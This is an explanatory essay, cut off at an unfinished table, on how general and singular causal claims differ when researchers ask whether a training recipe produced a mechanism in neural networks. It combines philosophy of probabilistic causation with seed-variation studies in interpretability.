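# Singular and general causal claims about training recipes and the mechanisms they produce

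## Two causal claims about a trained network

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, together with a fixed rule for turning an input into an output. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network then carries out some internal computation that its designers never specified. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what that computation is.

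Once researchers have found a mechanism in a trained network, they often want to know what produced it. They can make a general claim, that a training recipe tends to produce the mechanism, or a singular claim, that the recipe produced it in this particular network. The two claims sound alike, but evidence for one may not settle the other.

### Recipes, runs and seeds

A *recipe* is everything the experimenter fixes before training: the architecture (the network's layout), the data, the objective that scores the outputs, the optimizer that uses those scores to update the weights, and the schedule. A *run* is one execution of a recipe, from initial weights to finished network. Recipes leave some things to chance, mainly the initial weights and the order of the examples. A *seed* is the number that fixes those random draws for one run. A *checkpoint* is the saved state of a run at one training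 step. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how language models learn to handle ambiguous words, compared nine seeds of a small model, Pythia-14M, at 154 checkpoints each.

The seed can affect something as important as which computation a network learns, because training corrects the network only where its outputs on the training examples fall short. If two different computations both give the right answer on every example, something other than the examples must determine which one the network learns.

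Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, deliberately created this situation by training small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Every valid string in the training data was properly nested, like (()), and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore label all the training strings correctly by either checking the nesting or counting. They kept strings like ))((, which have equal numbers but bad nesting, for testing, because the two methods give different answers on them.

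They tried 18 recipes, which differed in the number of layers, the number of attention heads per layer (the components that decide which parts of the input to draw on) and the strength of weight decay, which penalizes large weights. They ran each recipe 15 times, using five sets of initial weights with three data orders each. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of the familiar kind, but their accuracy on the test strings varied widely. In the most extreme cases, changing only the initial weights, or only the data order, changed accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points.

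The 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 15 from each of two recipes, are the clearest case. On the test strings, 18 relied on the first symbol alone, a crude shortcut that they did not use on familiar strings, and the other 12 counted. If each recipe always gave the same result, the number using the shortcut would be 0, 15 or 30, so at least one recipe led to both results.

### What counts as one mechanism

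A *mechanism* is the internal computation by which a network produces a given behaviour, described at a stated level of detail. A well-known case shows what happens when the level of detail is left unstated.

The case is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do this on a 59-hour clock and reported two algorithms. Both begin by placing each number on a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the numbers' angles and reads off the result. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the numbers and gets the result from the slice of the disc it lies in. This works poorly when the numbers are almost opposite each other, because the midpoint then falls near the centre, where all the slices meet.

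That weakness gives Pizza a signature. Let w be the angle between consecutive numbers. For inputs a and b, the Clock score for a candidate answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. The Pizza score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence, along with a second test, and saw networks switch sharply from Pizza to Clock as they turned up the strength of the attention mechanism. (Attention strength and network width, the main things they varied, belong to the recipe. So their main experiments are evidence about differences between recipes more than between seeds.)

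*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later overturned much of this account. Instead of examining neurons one by one, it grouped all the neurons that respond at the same frequency and studied each group as a single object. In both the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the same disc. The dependence on a − b, which was supposed to distinguish the Pizza network, also appeared in the Clock network. The paper concludes that both architectures implement the same algorithm, and that the true Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

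McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that, at a more abstract level, both kinds of network use a single algorithm. This algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by combining several pieces of partial information about it. But they acknowledged low-level differences between the two kinds of network.

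All this concerns one toy task, and other pairs of mechanisms may not merge in the same way. But it does mean that the claim "these two networks use different mechanisms" is incomplete without a stated level of detail.

### Run 17

In an invented example, a small transformer can solve a task by mechanism M or mechanism N, and inspection always reveals which. An experimenter trains 100 networks with recipe A, each from its own seed, and another 100 with recipe B. M appears in 80 of the recipe A networks and 20 of the recipe B networks, and the rest have N. Run 17, one of the recipe A networks, has M.

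Two causal claims are now available:

- **The general claim:** recipe A tends to produce M.
- **The singular claim:** recipe A produced M in run 17.

The general claim is about a population of runs and mentions none of them in particular. It also involves a comparison, here with recipe B. (The formal version, due to the philosopher Ellery Eells, adds that A must raise the probability of M whatever the other causes of M happen to be.)

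The singular claim is about run 17. The tallies are relevant to it but don't settle it, because 20 networks developed M without recipe A, and run 17 might have done so too. The cause in a singular claim can also be smaller than a recipe. For example, someone might claim that one batch of examples early in training produced M in run 17.

Both claims depend on how finely the experimenter distinguishes M from N. Suppose M and N turned out to be two descriptions of one underlying algorithm, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think Clock and Pizza are. At that coarser level, both tallies would be 100. Recipe A would then have no more tendency than B to produce the algorithm, so the general claim would be false of that algorithm. The original tallies could still be right about the finer difference between M and N, if there is one.

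### Smoking and David's cancer

Philosophers have long argued about such pairs of claims, mostly using medical examples. Hitchcock (1995), in *The Mishap of Reichenbach Fall*, opens with "David's smoking caused him to develop lung cancer" and "Smoking causes lung cancer", and asks how the two are related. One answer, which he traces to David Hume, is that a singular claim is true because it falls under a universal regularity. Donald Davidson agreed, but added that a person can know the singular claim is true without knowing which law covers it.

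Davidson's addition suits neural networks rather well. "Recipe A gives M" fails in 20 runs out of 100, so it is not a universal regularity. "Recipe A with run 17's seed gives M" might be one, if the hardware and software repeat their calculations exactly. But that regularity covers only one seed, so we can't infer from it what recipe A does with other seeds. We also can't infer that recipe A made the difference, because the same seed might have given M under recipe B.

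The two claims differ in a way that doesn't depend on any theory of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), "cause" works as a success verb in singular claims. If David's smoking caused his cancer, then David smoked and David got cancer. In the same way, "recipe A produced M in run 17" implies that run 17 used recipe A and that run 17 has M. If a second look at the network shows that it has N instead of M, the singular claim is false. The general claim is barely affected, because the number of recipe A runs with M only drops from 80 to 79.

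A general causal claim can be true even if no instance of it has ever occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives Eells's example that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one. Likewise, a recipe that no one has yet run can have a tendency to produce M, although establishing that it does is a separate problem.

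According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, I. J. Good in the early 1960s, Elliott Sober in 1985 and Eells in 1991 defended separate theories for the two kinds of causation. The entry lists Hitchcock's 1995 paper as a different response. Eells calls the general kind *type-level* causation and the singular kind *token-level* causation, which other writers call "actual causation". In *Token-level probabilistic causation*, Eells (1991) writes that token causation holds between two concrete events that actually occur, while type-level causation holds between properties.

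### How a mechanism works and how it arose

The claim that *M is how this network computes the answer* is easy to confuse with both of these. It is also causal, but it concerns causes that operate inside the finished network, between an input and an output, rather than anything about training. Similarly, a pathologist can describe exactly how a tumour blocks an airway without knowing whether the patient smoked.

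Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) emphasize the same distinction in *Position*, a paper calling for a science of training. They write that most work in mechanistic interpretability answers "what computations does this model perform?" but not "why did these computations develop?" They also point out that most studies of circuits (the parts of a network that together carry out one task) examine a single model, and often a single checkpoint.

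The claim about how a network works is hard to establish even on its own. In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues found attention heads that tracked where a string broke the nesting rule, and networks with such heads were more likely to follow that rule on the test strings. To test whether the heads helped the networks apply the rule, the researchers forced every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols. Accuracy by the nesting rule fell in networks with one type of tracking head but rose in networks with the other, which suggests that the second type had been working against the rule, even though its presence was a reliable sign that a network followed it.

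Accuracy on familiar strings, meanwhile, dropped by only 0.6% on average. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits may make up for the damage on these strings. If so, when an ablation (disabling a component to see what changes) has little effect, that is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

Even a perfect match between a proposed circuit and a network's behaviour may not identify a single mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched the possible explanations of very small networks trained on logical functions. They found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error, and several interpretations that fitted each circuit.

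These difficulties also affect claims about origin. The count of 80 in 100 is only as accurate as the method used to sort the networks into M and N, and any account of what produced M in run 17 is wrong if run 17 doesn't have M. The invented example avoids this problem by stipulating that inspection is always correct. Claims about which mechanism a network uses don't depend on claims about origin, though. A researcher could analyze run 17 completely, prove that it computes its answers by M, and still have no other runs to count and no record of how this one developed M.

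## The general claim: a recipe raises the probability of a mechanism

A tendency is a pattern across many runs, and it doesn't have to show up in every one. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though many smokers never develop it. Philosophers who explain causation in terms of probability start from cases like this. On their view, a cause only has to make its effect more likely, not guarantee it.

In the invented example, M has a probability of 0.8 under recipe A and 0.2 under recipe B, so A passes this first test easily. (Treat these figures as the true probabilities. How closely a tally of 100 runs approximates them is a separate, statistical question.)

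But an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the test is too simple. Suppose country people smoke much more than city people, and city pollution is an even stronger cause of lung cancer than smoking. Smokers might then get less lung cancer overall than non-smokers, even though smoking raises the risk in both the country and the city. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

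Anyone who compares networks that other people have trained could make the same mistake. If the teams that favour recipe A also use a data mixture that makes M rare, M could be less common among recipe A networks than among others, even though A raises the probability of M on every mixture.

### Holding the other causes fixed

The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms pointed out this problem at about the same time, around 1980, and both proposed comparing like with like. Eells developed the idea furthest, in *Probabilistic Causality* (1991). Put in terms of recipes, his condition is that A is a cause of M in a population of runs if

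P(M | A, K) > P(M | B, K) for every background context K.

The left side is the probability that a run has M, given that it uses A in context K. (Eells himself compares a factor with its absence. Naming an alternative, B, is a later refinement.)

A training recipe includes the model size, the data and the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), which seems to leave nothing for K to hold fixed. So A and B have to stand for only the part where two recipes differ, such as the optimizer, while the settings they share can vary across the population.

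Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, describes how to construct the contexts:

1. List every other factor that makes a difference to the probability of M under A or under B. Model size, data mixture and learning rate might all qualify. A factor belongs on the list even if it matters under only one of the two.
2. Cross off anything that the choice between A and B affects, and anything that M affects. Also cross off side effects of the intermediate steps through which A produces M.
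3. Form every possible combination of the factors that remain. Each combination is one background context.

Two model sizes, three data mixtures and four learning rates would give 24 contexts. To test whether weight decay promotes the nesting check in the parentheses experiment, one would compare decay strengths separately for each combination of layers and attention heads.

The second step is there because holding too much fixed can hide a real cause. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by leaving pollutants in the lungs. Then smokers would have no higher risk than nonsmokers with equally polluted lungs, and smoking would look harmless. Likewise, if recipe A leads to M only through a feature that forms early in training, A would not raise the probability of M among runs that all have the feature, even though A is why most of them have it.

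Following these steps requires prior causal knowledge, so the theory can't define causation in purely probabilistic terms. It does provide a classification. A is a *positive* cause of M if it raises the probability of M in every context, a *negative* cause if it lowers that probability in every context, and *neutral* if it never changes it. In all other cases A is a *mixed* cause.

These labels apply only relative to a population, and Eells also requires a population type. Hitchcock suggests picturing the type as a chancy set-up that produces populations. For run 17, the set-up might be "draw a fresh seed and train a small transformer on this task with A or B", and the 200 networks are one population it produced. The probability of M under A is the long-run share of recipe A networks that would have M if the set-up kept producing populations. The claim changes if the set-up also includes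 large models.

The population type also determines which factors count as background, including whether the seed does. The three steps would seem to put the seed into K, because it makes a difference to M and doesn't depend on the recipe. But if runs repeat exactly, fixing the seed makes every probability 0 or 1. A would then be a positive cause of M only if every seed gave M under A and N under B. The 20 recipe A networks with N rule that out.

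In his half of Sober and Papineau's *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation* (1986), Elliott Sober explicitly assumes that these probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. For training, the obvious way to satisfy this assumption is to choose a population type that doesn't distinguish between seeds. The probability of M in a context is then an average over the random draws.

### When the contexts disagree

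Suppose the experimenter now repeats the comparison with large models, and that model size is the only other cause of M.

| Context | M under A | M under B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| Large models | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.65 | 0.40 | +0.25 |

Does A cause M in the combined population? Philosophers have proposed at least three rules, and they don't all give the same answer:

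- **Unanimity (Eells):** A must raise the probability of M in every context. It doesn't, so A is a mixed cause.
- **Raised in some, lowered in none (Skyrms and Sober):** A fails this rule too, because of the large models. If both recipes had given M at 0.6 in large models, A would have passed this rule and still failed Eells's.
- **Weighted average (John Dupré):** A must raise the average probability of M, with each context weighted by its share of the population. A passes, by 0.65 to 0.40.

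In symbols, the third rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* formulates it, requires that

Σ P(M | A, K) · P(K) > Σ P(M | B, K) · P(K),

where the sums run over all contexts K.

Eells's main defence of unanimity is that his terms can express everything Skyrms's can, and more. For example, someone can report that A is a positive cause in small models, a negative one in large models and a mixed one overall. He concedes that other ways of dividing up the cases are just as legitimate and may be more useful for some purposes.

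The obvious objection to the unanimity rule is that hardly any causal claim satisfies it. In *Probabilistic Causality*, Dupré (1990) imagines that smoking multiplies the average risk of lung cancer by 12 but protects a small minority of people because of their constitution. Under the rule, "smoking causes lung cancer" is then false. Since nobody could ever rule out such a minority, nobody has good reason to believe the claim. Dupré objects that philosophy would then have vindicated "the apologists for the tobacco industry."

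Eells replied that the claim only needs the right population. On his account, smoking causes cancer in people without the unusual constitution, prevents it in people with it, and has a mixed effect in the population as a whole. Dupré answered that nobody could then know which population a causal claim is about until they had identified every relevant factor. If 31 yes-or-no factors affect heart attacks, there are 2³¹ contexts, or about two billion. Dupré noted that this is comparable to the number of people alive, so many contexts would be empty and the average one would contain about one person.

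In training, the experimenter chooses the population, so "small transformers on this task" is much easier to pin down than "people without the unusual constitution". But ten settings with two values each make 1,024 contexts, and testing unanimity with 100 runs of each of the two recipes in every context would take 204,800 runs. Researchers are unlikely to do this except with tiny networks.

The Skyrms and Sober rule is weaker than strict unanimity and avoids silly counterexamples from contexts in which the cause makes no difference. Twardy and Korb (2004), in *A Criterion of Probabilistic Causation*, mention a poison with a perfect antidote. The poison makes no difference to people who have taken the antidote, so under strict unanimity it doesn't cause death. Likewise, no recipe would cause M under strict unanimity, because with a learning rate of zero the weights never change and M is no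 likelier under A than under B. Sober calls the weaker rule the more plausible of the two, though his own arguments don't depend on the choice. Even under the weaker rule, a single context in which the effect reverses, however rare, defeats a general causal claim.

Twardy and Korb also object that unanimity ignores the size of an effect. If a treatment raises the chance of survival by 300% in one group of cancer patients and by 5% in another, both count simply as "raised". Twardy and Korb would tie each causal claim to a context so uniform that no further factor changes the probability.

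The weighted average does take size into account. Sober uses the same average, here 0.25, to measure the strength of a cause, but not to decide whether something is a cause. The average also fits ordinary speech, since people probably wouldn't retract the claim that smoking causes cancer because of a rare gene that made smoking protective. Hitchcock (2001), in *Causal Generalizations and Good Advice*, asks how many exceptions a population could contain before that claim stopped being accurate.

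Under Dupré's rule, if w is the share of large models, the average probabilities of M are 0.8 − 0.3w with A and 0.2 + 0.4w with B, which are equal when w is 6/7. So A causes M in a population with 80% large models, where the averages are 0.56 and 0.52. With 90% large models, the averages are 0.53 and 0.56, so A prevents M.

Eells thought this was absurd. He described a case in which smoking lowers the risk of heart attacks for people who exercise and raises it for people who don't, so that under Dupré's rule the effect of smoking depends on how many people exercise. Dupré accepts this. If human biochemistry had been different, smoking might have protected the heart, and he sees no reason why exercise habits should matter less than biochemistry. When Eells called average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept", Dupré replied that the fault might lie with the world rather than the concept.

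Eells's rejection of averages is hard to maintain for neural networks, since even the 0.8 for small models is an average over seeds. If some sets of initial weights favour M under B and N under A, the reversal that disqualifies A in large models also occurs among small models, where nobody has looked for it. Still, "A causes M" would badly mislead a team that trains only large models. Dupré would say that the reversal in large models usefully adds to the claim without refuting it, which is true, but the addition only helps if someone reports it.

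The Stanford Encyclopedia's supplement treats the dispute as one about the best use of the word "cause", since the two sides don't seem to disagree about which factors are relevant. That seems right, at least for recipes. Someone who knows the four probabilities in the table and the mix of model sizes learns nothing more about training from being told whether A "causes" M. The choice of rule matters when a paper reports only whether A causes M. Among small models, such as the one trained in run 17, A is a cause of M under all three rules.

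### Weight decay of 0.1, compared with what?

So far A has had only one alternative, but most settings have many possible values. Suppose we test the claim "weight decay of 0.1 causes M" by comparing 0.1 with its absence. The absence of 0.1 could be 0, 0.01 or 1, and each might give M at a different rate.

Eells called this the problem of disjunctive causal factors, because "not 0.1" is a disjunction of all the other possible values. Hitchcock explains it in his 1993 paper with an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Patients recover with probability 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose of a drug and 0.9 on a strong dose. If the patients who don't get the moderate dose are split equally between the other two groups, their probability of recovery is 0.55. That is higher than 0.4, so the moderate dose apparently prevents recovery. If placebo patients outnumber strong-dose patients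 by more than five to two, the same dose appears to cause recovery. But whether a drug works should depend on chemistry and physiology, not on how many other people get each dose.

Suppose weight decay follows the same pattern, and the probability of M is 0.2 with a decay of 0, 0.4 with 0.1, and 0.9 with 1. Whether 0.1 "causes M" would then depend on how often other people train with 0 or with 1. The claim is true when 0.1 is compared with 0 and false when it is compared with 1, so it has no definite truth value until someone names a contrast recipe.

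Hitchcock considers three ways out before offering his own. Humphreys proposed giving each cause a neutral state, such as the placebo, and always comparing with that. This works well enough for weight decay, where zero is a natural baseline, but badly for blood pressure, since a dangerously high pressure is much better for survival than a pressure of zero. Learning rates have the same problem, because nearly any rate that ever gives M would count as a cause of it when compared with a rate of zero.

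Eells proposed holding fixed what each patient would have received instead. In the drug trial, a patient who didn't get the moderate dose would have been equally likely to get either of the other two treatments, so the moderate dose is again compared with 0.55 and still counts as harmful.

The third option, adapted from the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, is to make the alternative part of the claim, as in "0.1 rather than 0". Hitchcock thinks this is the best of the three, but it doesn't help when the cause covers several values. Suppose the probability of surviving without complications is 0.2 on the placebo, 0.3 on the moderate dose and 0.1 on the strong dose. Whether taking the drug, at whatever dose, promotes healthy survival compared with the placebo depends on the mix of doses. "Using weight decay causes M" could be indeterminate in the same way, even with zero as the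 stated contrast.

His own solution is to stop looking for a yes or no. The causal relevance of weight decay to M, within a context K, is the whole function

f(x) = P(M | weight decay = x, K),

which assigns a probability of M to every setting x. In a mixed population there is one such function for each context. Ordinary causal claims give partial information about these functions. "Weight decay of 0.1, rather than 0, causes M" means that f(0.1) > f(0). "Strong enough weight decay makes M almost certain" describes the upper end of the curve, which no comparison of two settings could do. And a setting may have its greatest effect somewhere in the middle, as blood pressure does for survival, so that "more of it promotes M" is true over one range and false over another.

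Whether a causal claim is true can depend on what the cause is compared with, even when the facts stay the same. In Hitchcock's 1995 paper, a surgeon general in a country where almost everyone smokes two packs a day could correctly say that smoking only one pack a day inhibits lung cancer.

Hitchcock defends the function by arguing that it contains all the causal information a decision requires. A doctor who knows the chance of recovery at every dose, along with the side effects and the price, doesn't also need to know whether 0.4 "really" counts as promoting recovery. The same goes for someone choosing a weight decay. The drawback is that causes no longer divide objectively into positive and negative, since on Hitchcock's view those words only roughly describe a curve. In practice, experimenters will know the curve at only a few points, so they have to use contrasts anyway.

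### From correlation to a causal comparison

Dupré describes the ideal experiment on smoking, in which researchers take a large random sample of infants, divide them into two groups and force one group to smoke for life. This would be unethical with people, but researchers can do more or less the same thing with networks. They decide which runs get recipe A and which get recipe B, and draw the seeds at random.

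That is enough to remove the problem of the smokers in the countryside. In a collection of networks trained by other people, whatever led a team to choose recipe A may also have affected M in some other way. In the experiment, both groups draw their initial weights from the same source, and those weights don't affect which recipe a run gets. If everything else is also equal, any difference in the rate of M comes from the recipes or from chance, and more runs reduce the part due to chance.

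The experimenter doesn't need a list of every cause of M for this to work. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, stresses that researchers have to deal only with common causes, meaning factors that affect both the supposed cause and the supposed effect.

Weinberger argues in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* (2025) that the older debate blurred the distinction between confounding (a bias in the estimate of an effect) and heterogeneity (an effect that varies between contexts). Eells defended unanimity partly as a protection against spurious correlation, which is a problem of confounding, not heterogeneity. Suppose exercise lowers the risk of heart disease by 0.2 for people with a family history of it and by 0.1 for everyone else, and a quarter of the population has such a history. The average effect is 0.125, and a study without confounding can estimate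 it correctly even if nobody records family history.

Similarly, an experiment that trained equal numbers of small and large models would give correct rates, close to 0.65 and 0.40, but the reversal in large models would appear only if someone separated the results by size.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a difference between two recipes, say the optimizer, is responsible for M. The experimenter tries thirty learning rates with recipe A, keeps the best, and runs recipe B at a default rate. Every recipe A run now differs from every recipe B run in its learning rate as well as its optimizer, and running more seeds can't separate the two differences. The comparison of the complete recipes, learning rates included, is still sound, but it doesn't show that the optimizer is responsible for M. Tuning both recipes equally hard is fairer, though the chosen learning rates may still differ.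 Comparing the recipes across the same range of learning rates would be better still.

Discarding failed runs is harder to spot because it happens after training. Suppose that 60 of recipe B's 80 networks with N miss an accuracy threshold, and the experimenter drops them. Of B's 40 remaining networks, 20 have M. The rate of M under B rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and A's advantage halves, although training has not changed.

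Papineau illustrates the general problem with blood pressure. Anxiety and weight both raise it, so among people with the same blood pressure, the more anxious will tend to weigh less, even if neither affects the other. Whether a run passes the threshold likewise depends on both its recipe and its initial weights. Among the runs that pass, the two recipes may therefore differ in their initial weights, in which case drawing seeds at random has not made them comparable. For the same reason, the second step in building contexts excludes anything the choice of recipe affects. The rate of M among successful networks may be worth knowing, but the difference between the two recipes' rates isn't simply the effect of the recipe on M. The safest course is to count every run that was started, including the failures.

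### More than a tally of singular claims

"Recipe A tends to produce M" is not just a summary of many claims of the form "recipe A produced M in this run". Hitchcock's 1995 paper tests that reading on the claim that smoking causes cancer. The claim can't mean that smoking gives every smoker cancer, because many smokers never get it. It also can't mean only that smoking gives at least one smoker cancer. The runner Jim Fixx died because of his last run, yet nobody concludes that jogging causes death, and most people would say it's good for you.

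In the example, "A produced M in every run that used it" is false, since 20 of those runs have N. "In some run, the recipe produced M" is far too weak, because it could also be true of recipe B. B may have produced M in one of the 20 recipe B networks that have it, even though B makes M less likely than A does.

A tally also has nothing to count when a general claim has no instances, as with Eells's quart of plutonium. Hitchcock gives the example that eating a kilogram of uranium 235 causes death, and builds on it to argue that a general claim about probabilities, unlike a singular claim, implies nothing about what actually occurred. Even if smoking raises the probability of lung cancer, all the non-smokers in some population and none of the smokers could get it by chance. Similarly, ten runs of recipe A could all end up with N. The chance is only about one in ten million, but if it happened,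 a summary of the runs would include no case of M, even though A's tendency to produce M would be unchanged.

Hitchcock admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because it assumes that a probabilistic theory is right about general claims, which is part of what his opponents might dispute. Hausman, in *Causal Generalizations and Agency*, argues at length against Eells and holds that claims about types are generalizations about causal relations among particular events. Someone who shares Hausman's view could handle the uranium example by generalizing over possible cases as well as actual ones, and saying that eating a kilogram would kill people. But some runs of recipe A end up with N, so a generalization about A would have to specify the share of possible runs in which it produces M, and that share is very close to what Eells means by a probability.

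## What repeated training runs show about a recipe

An experimenter can't directly observe how likely a recipe is to produce M, so they have to estimate it by running the recipe several times with different seeds, identifying the mechanism in each network, and calculating the fraction that have M. The estimate can be wrong because there are too few runs or because the experimenter has misidentified some of the mechanisms.

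### How much a few seeds can show

Suppose all three runs of a recipe end up with M. If the true rate of M is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this is p³, and for n runs it is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the exact one-sided 95% lower bound on the rate:

p = 0.05^(1/n).

For three runs the bound is about 0.37. A recipe that gives M 37% of the time would give it in all three runs in one experiment out of 20. Ten runs out of ten raise the bound to 0.74, and it takes 59 out of 59 to reach 0.95.

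Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. No number of runs with M can show that a recipe always gives M, but one network with N is enough to show that it doesn't, provided the experimenter has identified N correctly.

A large difference between two recipes shows up in a few runs. Among the small models in the example, the true rate of M is 0.8 under A and 0.2 under the other recipe, so three runs of each would put A ahead about 90% of the time. But even if all three A networks had M and none of the others did, the evidence would be only borderline. If the recipe made no difference and three of the six networks had M, all three would be A networks by chance one time in 20. Among large models, where the rate is 0.5 under A and 0.6 under the other recipe, A would come out level or ahead about 9% of the time even with 100 runs of each. A reversal of that size is easy to miss,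 yet it is enough to defeat a general claim under Eells's unanimity rule.

Training language models repeatedly is expensive, so some researchers publish their runs for others to study. In 2022 Sellam and colleagues released MultiBERTs, a set of repeated training runs of the language model BERT. *PolyPythias* (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, added 45 runs to the Pythia family of small language models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes.

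In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia networks with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). In one task, the network sees the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. At the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million, all ten networks of each size could do this by the end of training. Some smaller networks never learned to.

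To find the mechanism behind the success, they also took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it, which had failed. This recovered most of the improvement, so success on the task seems to be a fair sign that a network has learned the relevant attention patterns.

Ten out of ten supports a lower bound of 0.74 at each of the two sizes, but only for this one prompt. Baherwani and colleagues used several prompts of the same kind in a further analysis of the largest networks, and kept only the networks that copied correctly on all of them. They list seven, and the lower bound for seven out of ten is about 0.39.

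The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues found that every one-layer network trained with weight decay learned to count, 15 out of 15 for each of four recipes. Fifteen independent runs would give a bound of 0.82. But each recipe's 15 runs used only five sets of initial weights. If the initial weights alone determined the outcome, each recipe would have only five independent draws, and the bound would be 0.55.

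Still, only 12 of the 30 one-layer networks without weight decay learned to count, so weight decay raises the probability of counting in one-layer networks. It also made counting more likely in three-layer networks, but in two-layer networks it made the nesting rule more likely. Across all three depths, weight decay is what Eells would call a mixed cause of counting.

### Outcomes that fall into clusters

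Runs of one recipe can look almost identical by one measure and very different by another. *PolyPythias* found language modelling largely stable across seeds. According to *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), larger models' predictions become more alike across seeds again late in training, while smaller models' predictions never do. Agreement is also higher for frequent words and function words than for rare words and content words.

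Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used far more seeds and looked at particular skills. They found that results often form two separate clusters, one for networks that have learned a skill and one for those that haven't.

For addition, they trained networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. One-layer networks all failed the test, however wide they were, although they were perfect on familiar lengths. The results for deeper networks split into two clusters, and the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. The most common result jumped at the size where the successful cluster became the larger one. Some smaller networks already had the skill, but someone who trained only one network per size could easily have concluded that it becomes possible only at that size.

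Another experiment is closer to a choice between M and N. The networks learned to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A network can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb (such as "does") or the auxiliary of the main clause, which is the correct rule. Both rules fit the question examples in training, but they produce different questions from the test sentences. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds for each recipe and varied the share of the data made up of other sentences that encourage the correct rule.

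When that share was 10%, some networks scored 0% on the test and others 80–100%. Larger shares made the correct rule more likely, but even at 100% some networks still moved the first auxiliary. Depth also affected the scores. With a share of 90%, three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%, which suggests that they followed neither rule consistently, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of 70% would describe a typical three-layer network well but hardly any six-layer network.

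The third experiment used an existing language model, Qwen2.5, and a multiple-choice exam called MMLU. Zhao and colleagues randomly reset the model's last attention layer and its output layer, then trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions, with 80 resets per mixture. In the smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter version, most networks scored near zero when exam questions made up 5% of the data, because they didn't produce answers in the required format. At 10%, the networks split into two clusters. Above 20%, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better.

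If we count that as success, 80 successes in 80 runs give a lower bound of 0.96 on the success rate. But every run started from the same pretrained model, and only the top layers were initialized at random, so the rate applies to the population type "reset the top of this model and train it again". It might be quite different if someone also repeated the original pretraining with new seeds.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured how much probability the networks gave to the correct answers. This check mattered because an all-or-nothing score could have created the clusters by giving a network that nearly gets an answer right the same score as one that is far off. Yet the distribution of ordinary training loss across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak. A stable overall loss is therefore poor evidence that a recipe always leads to the same mechanism.

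These are still tallies of behaviour, and networks that follow the same rule on the test sentences may compute it differently inside. Li and colleagues found that, among 79 networks trained on a similar question task, those with an attention head focused on the main clause's auxiliary tended to follow the correct rule. But disabling such heads hardly changed the networks' behaviour on the test sentences. So we can't tell how many networks use such a head to apply the rule just by counting the networks that have one.

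### Three seeds in each of 25 settings

In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) tried to map how the rule a network learns changes with the statistics of its training data. The map depended heavily on the random seed.

They trained transformers with 26 million parameters on artificial documents. Each document lists statements that assign values to attributes of various entities, followed by a question about one attribute. That attribute's old value appears several times, then a new value replaces it and appears once. The correct answer is the new value, which a network could find by choosing either the most recent value or the rarest. The two rules agree on every training document, so the training objective doesn't favour either.

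Liao and Liang tested 25 settings, combining five levels of redundancy (3, 5, 8, 12 or 16 copies of the old value) with five typical distances between the update and the question. They trained a network from each of three seeds in every setting, and all 75 networks reached at least 99.9% accuracy.

To distinguish between the rules, they edited new documents, keeping the first copy of the old value and changing all the others to the new value. This made the old value the rare one but left the last statement and the correct answer unchanged. The edit should raise the old value's probability relative to the new one in a network that favours rare values, and lower it in a network that favours repeated values. It should have no effect on a network that uses only recency.

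For each network, Liao and Liang recorded the share of edited documents on which the response favoured the rare value, referred to here as the rarity score. The table groups the 75 scores by redundancy, with 15 networks in each row.

| Copies of the old value | Mean rarity score | Lowest and highest network | Networks above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
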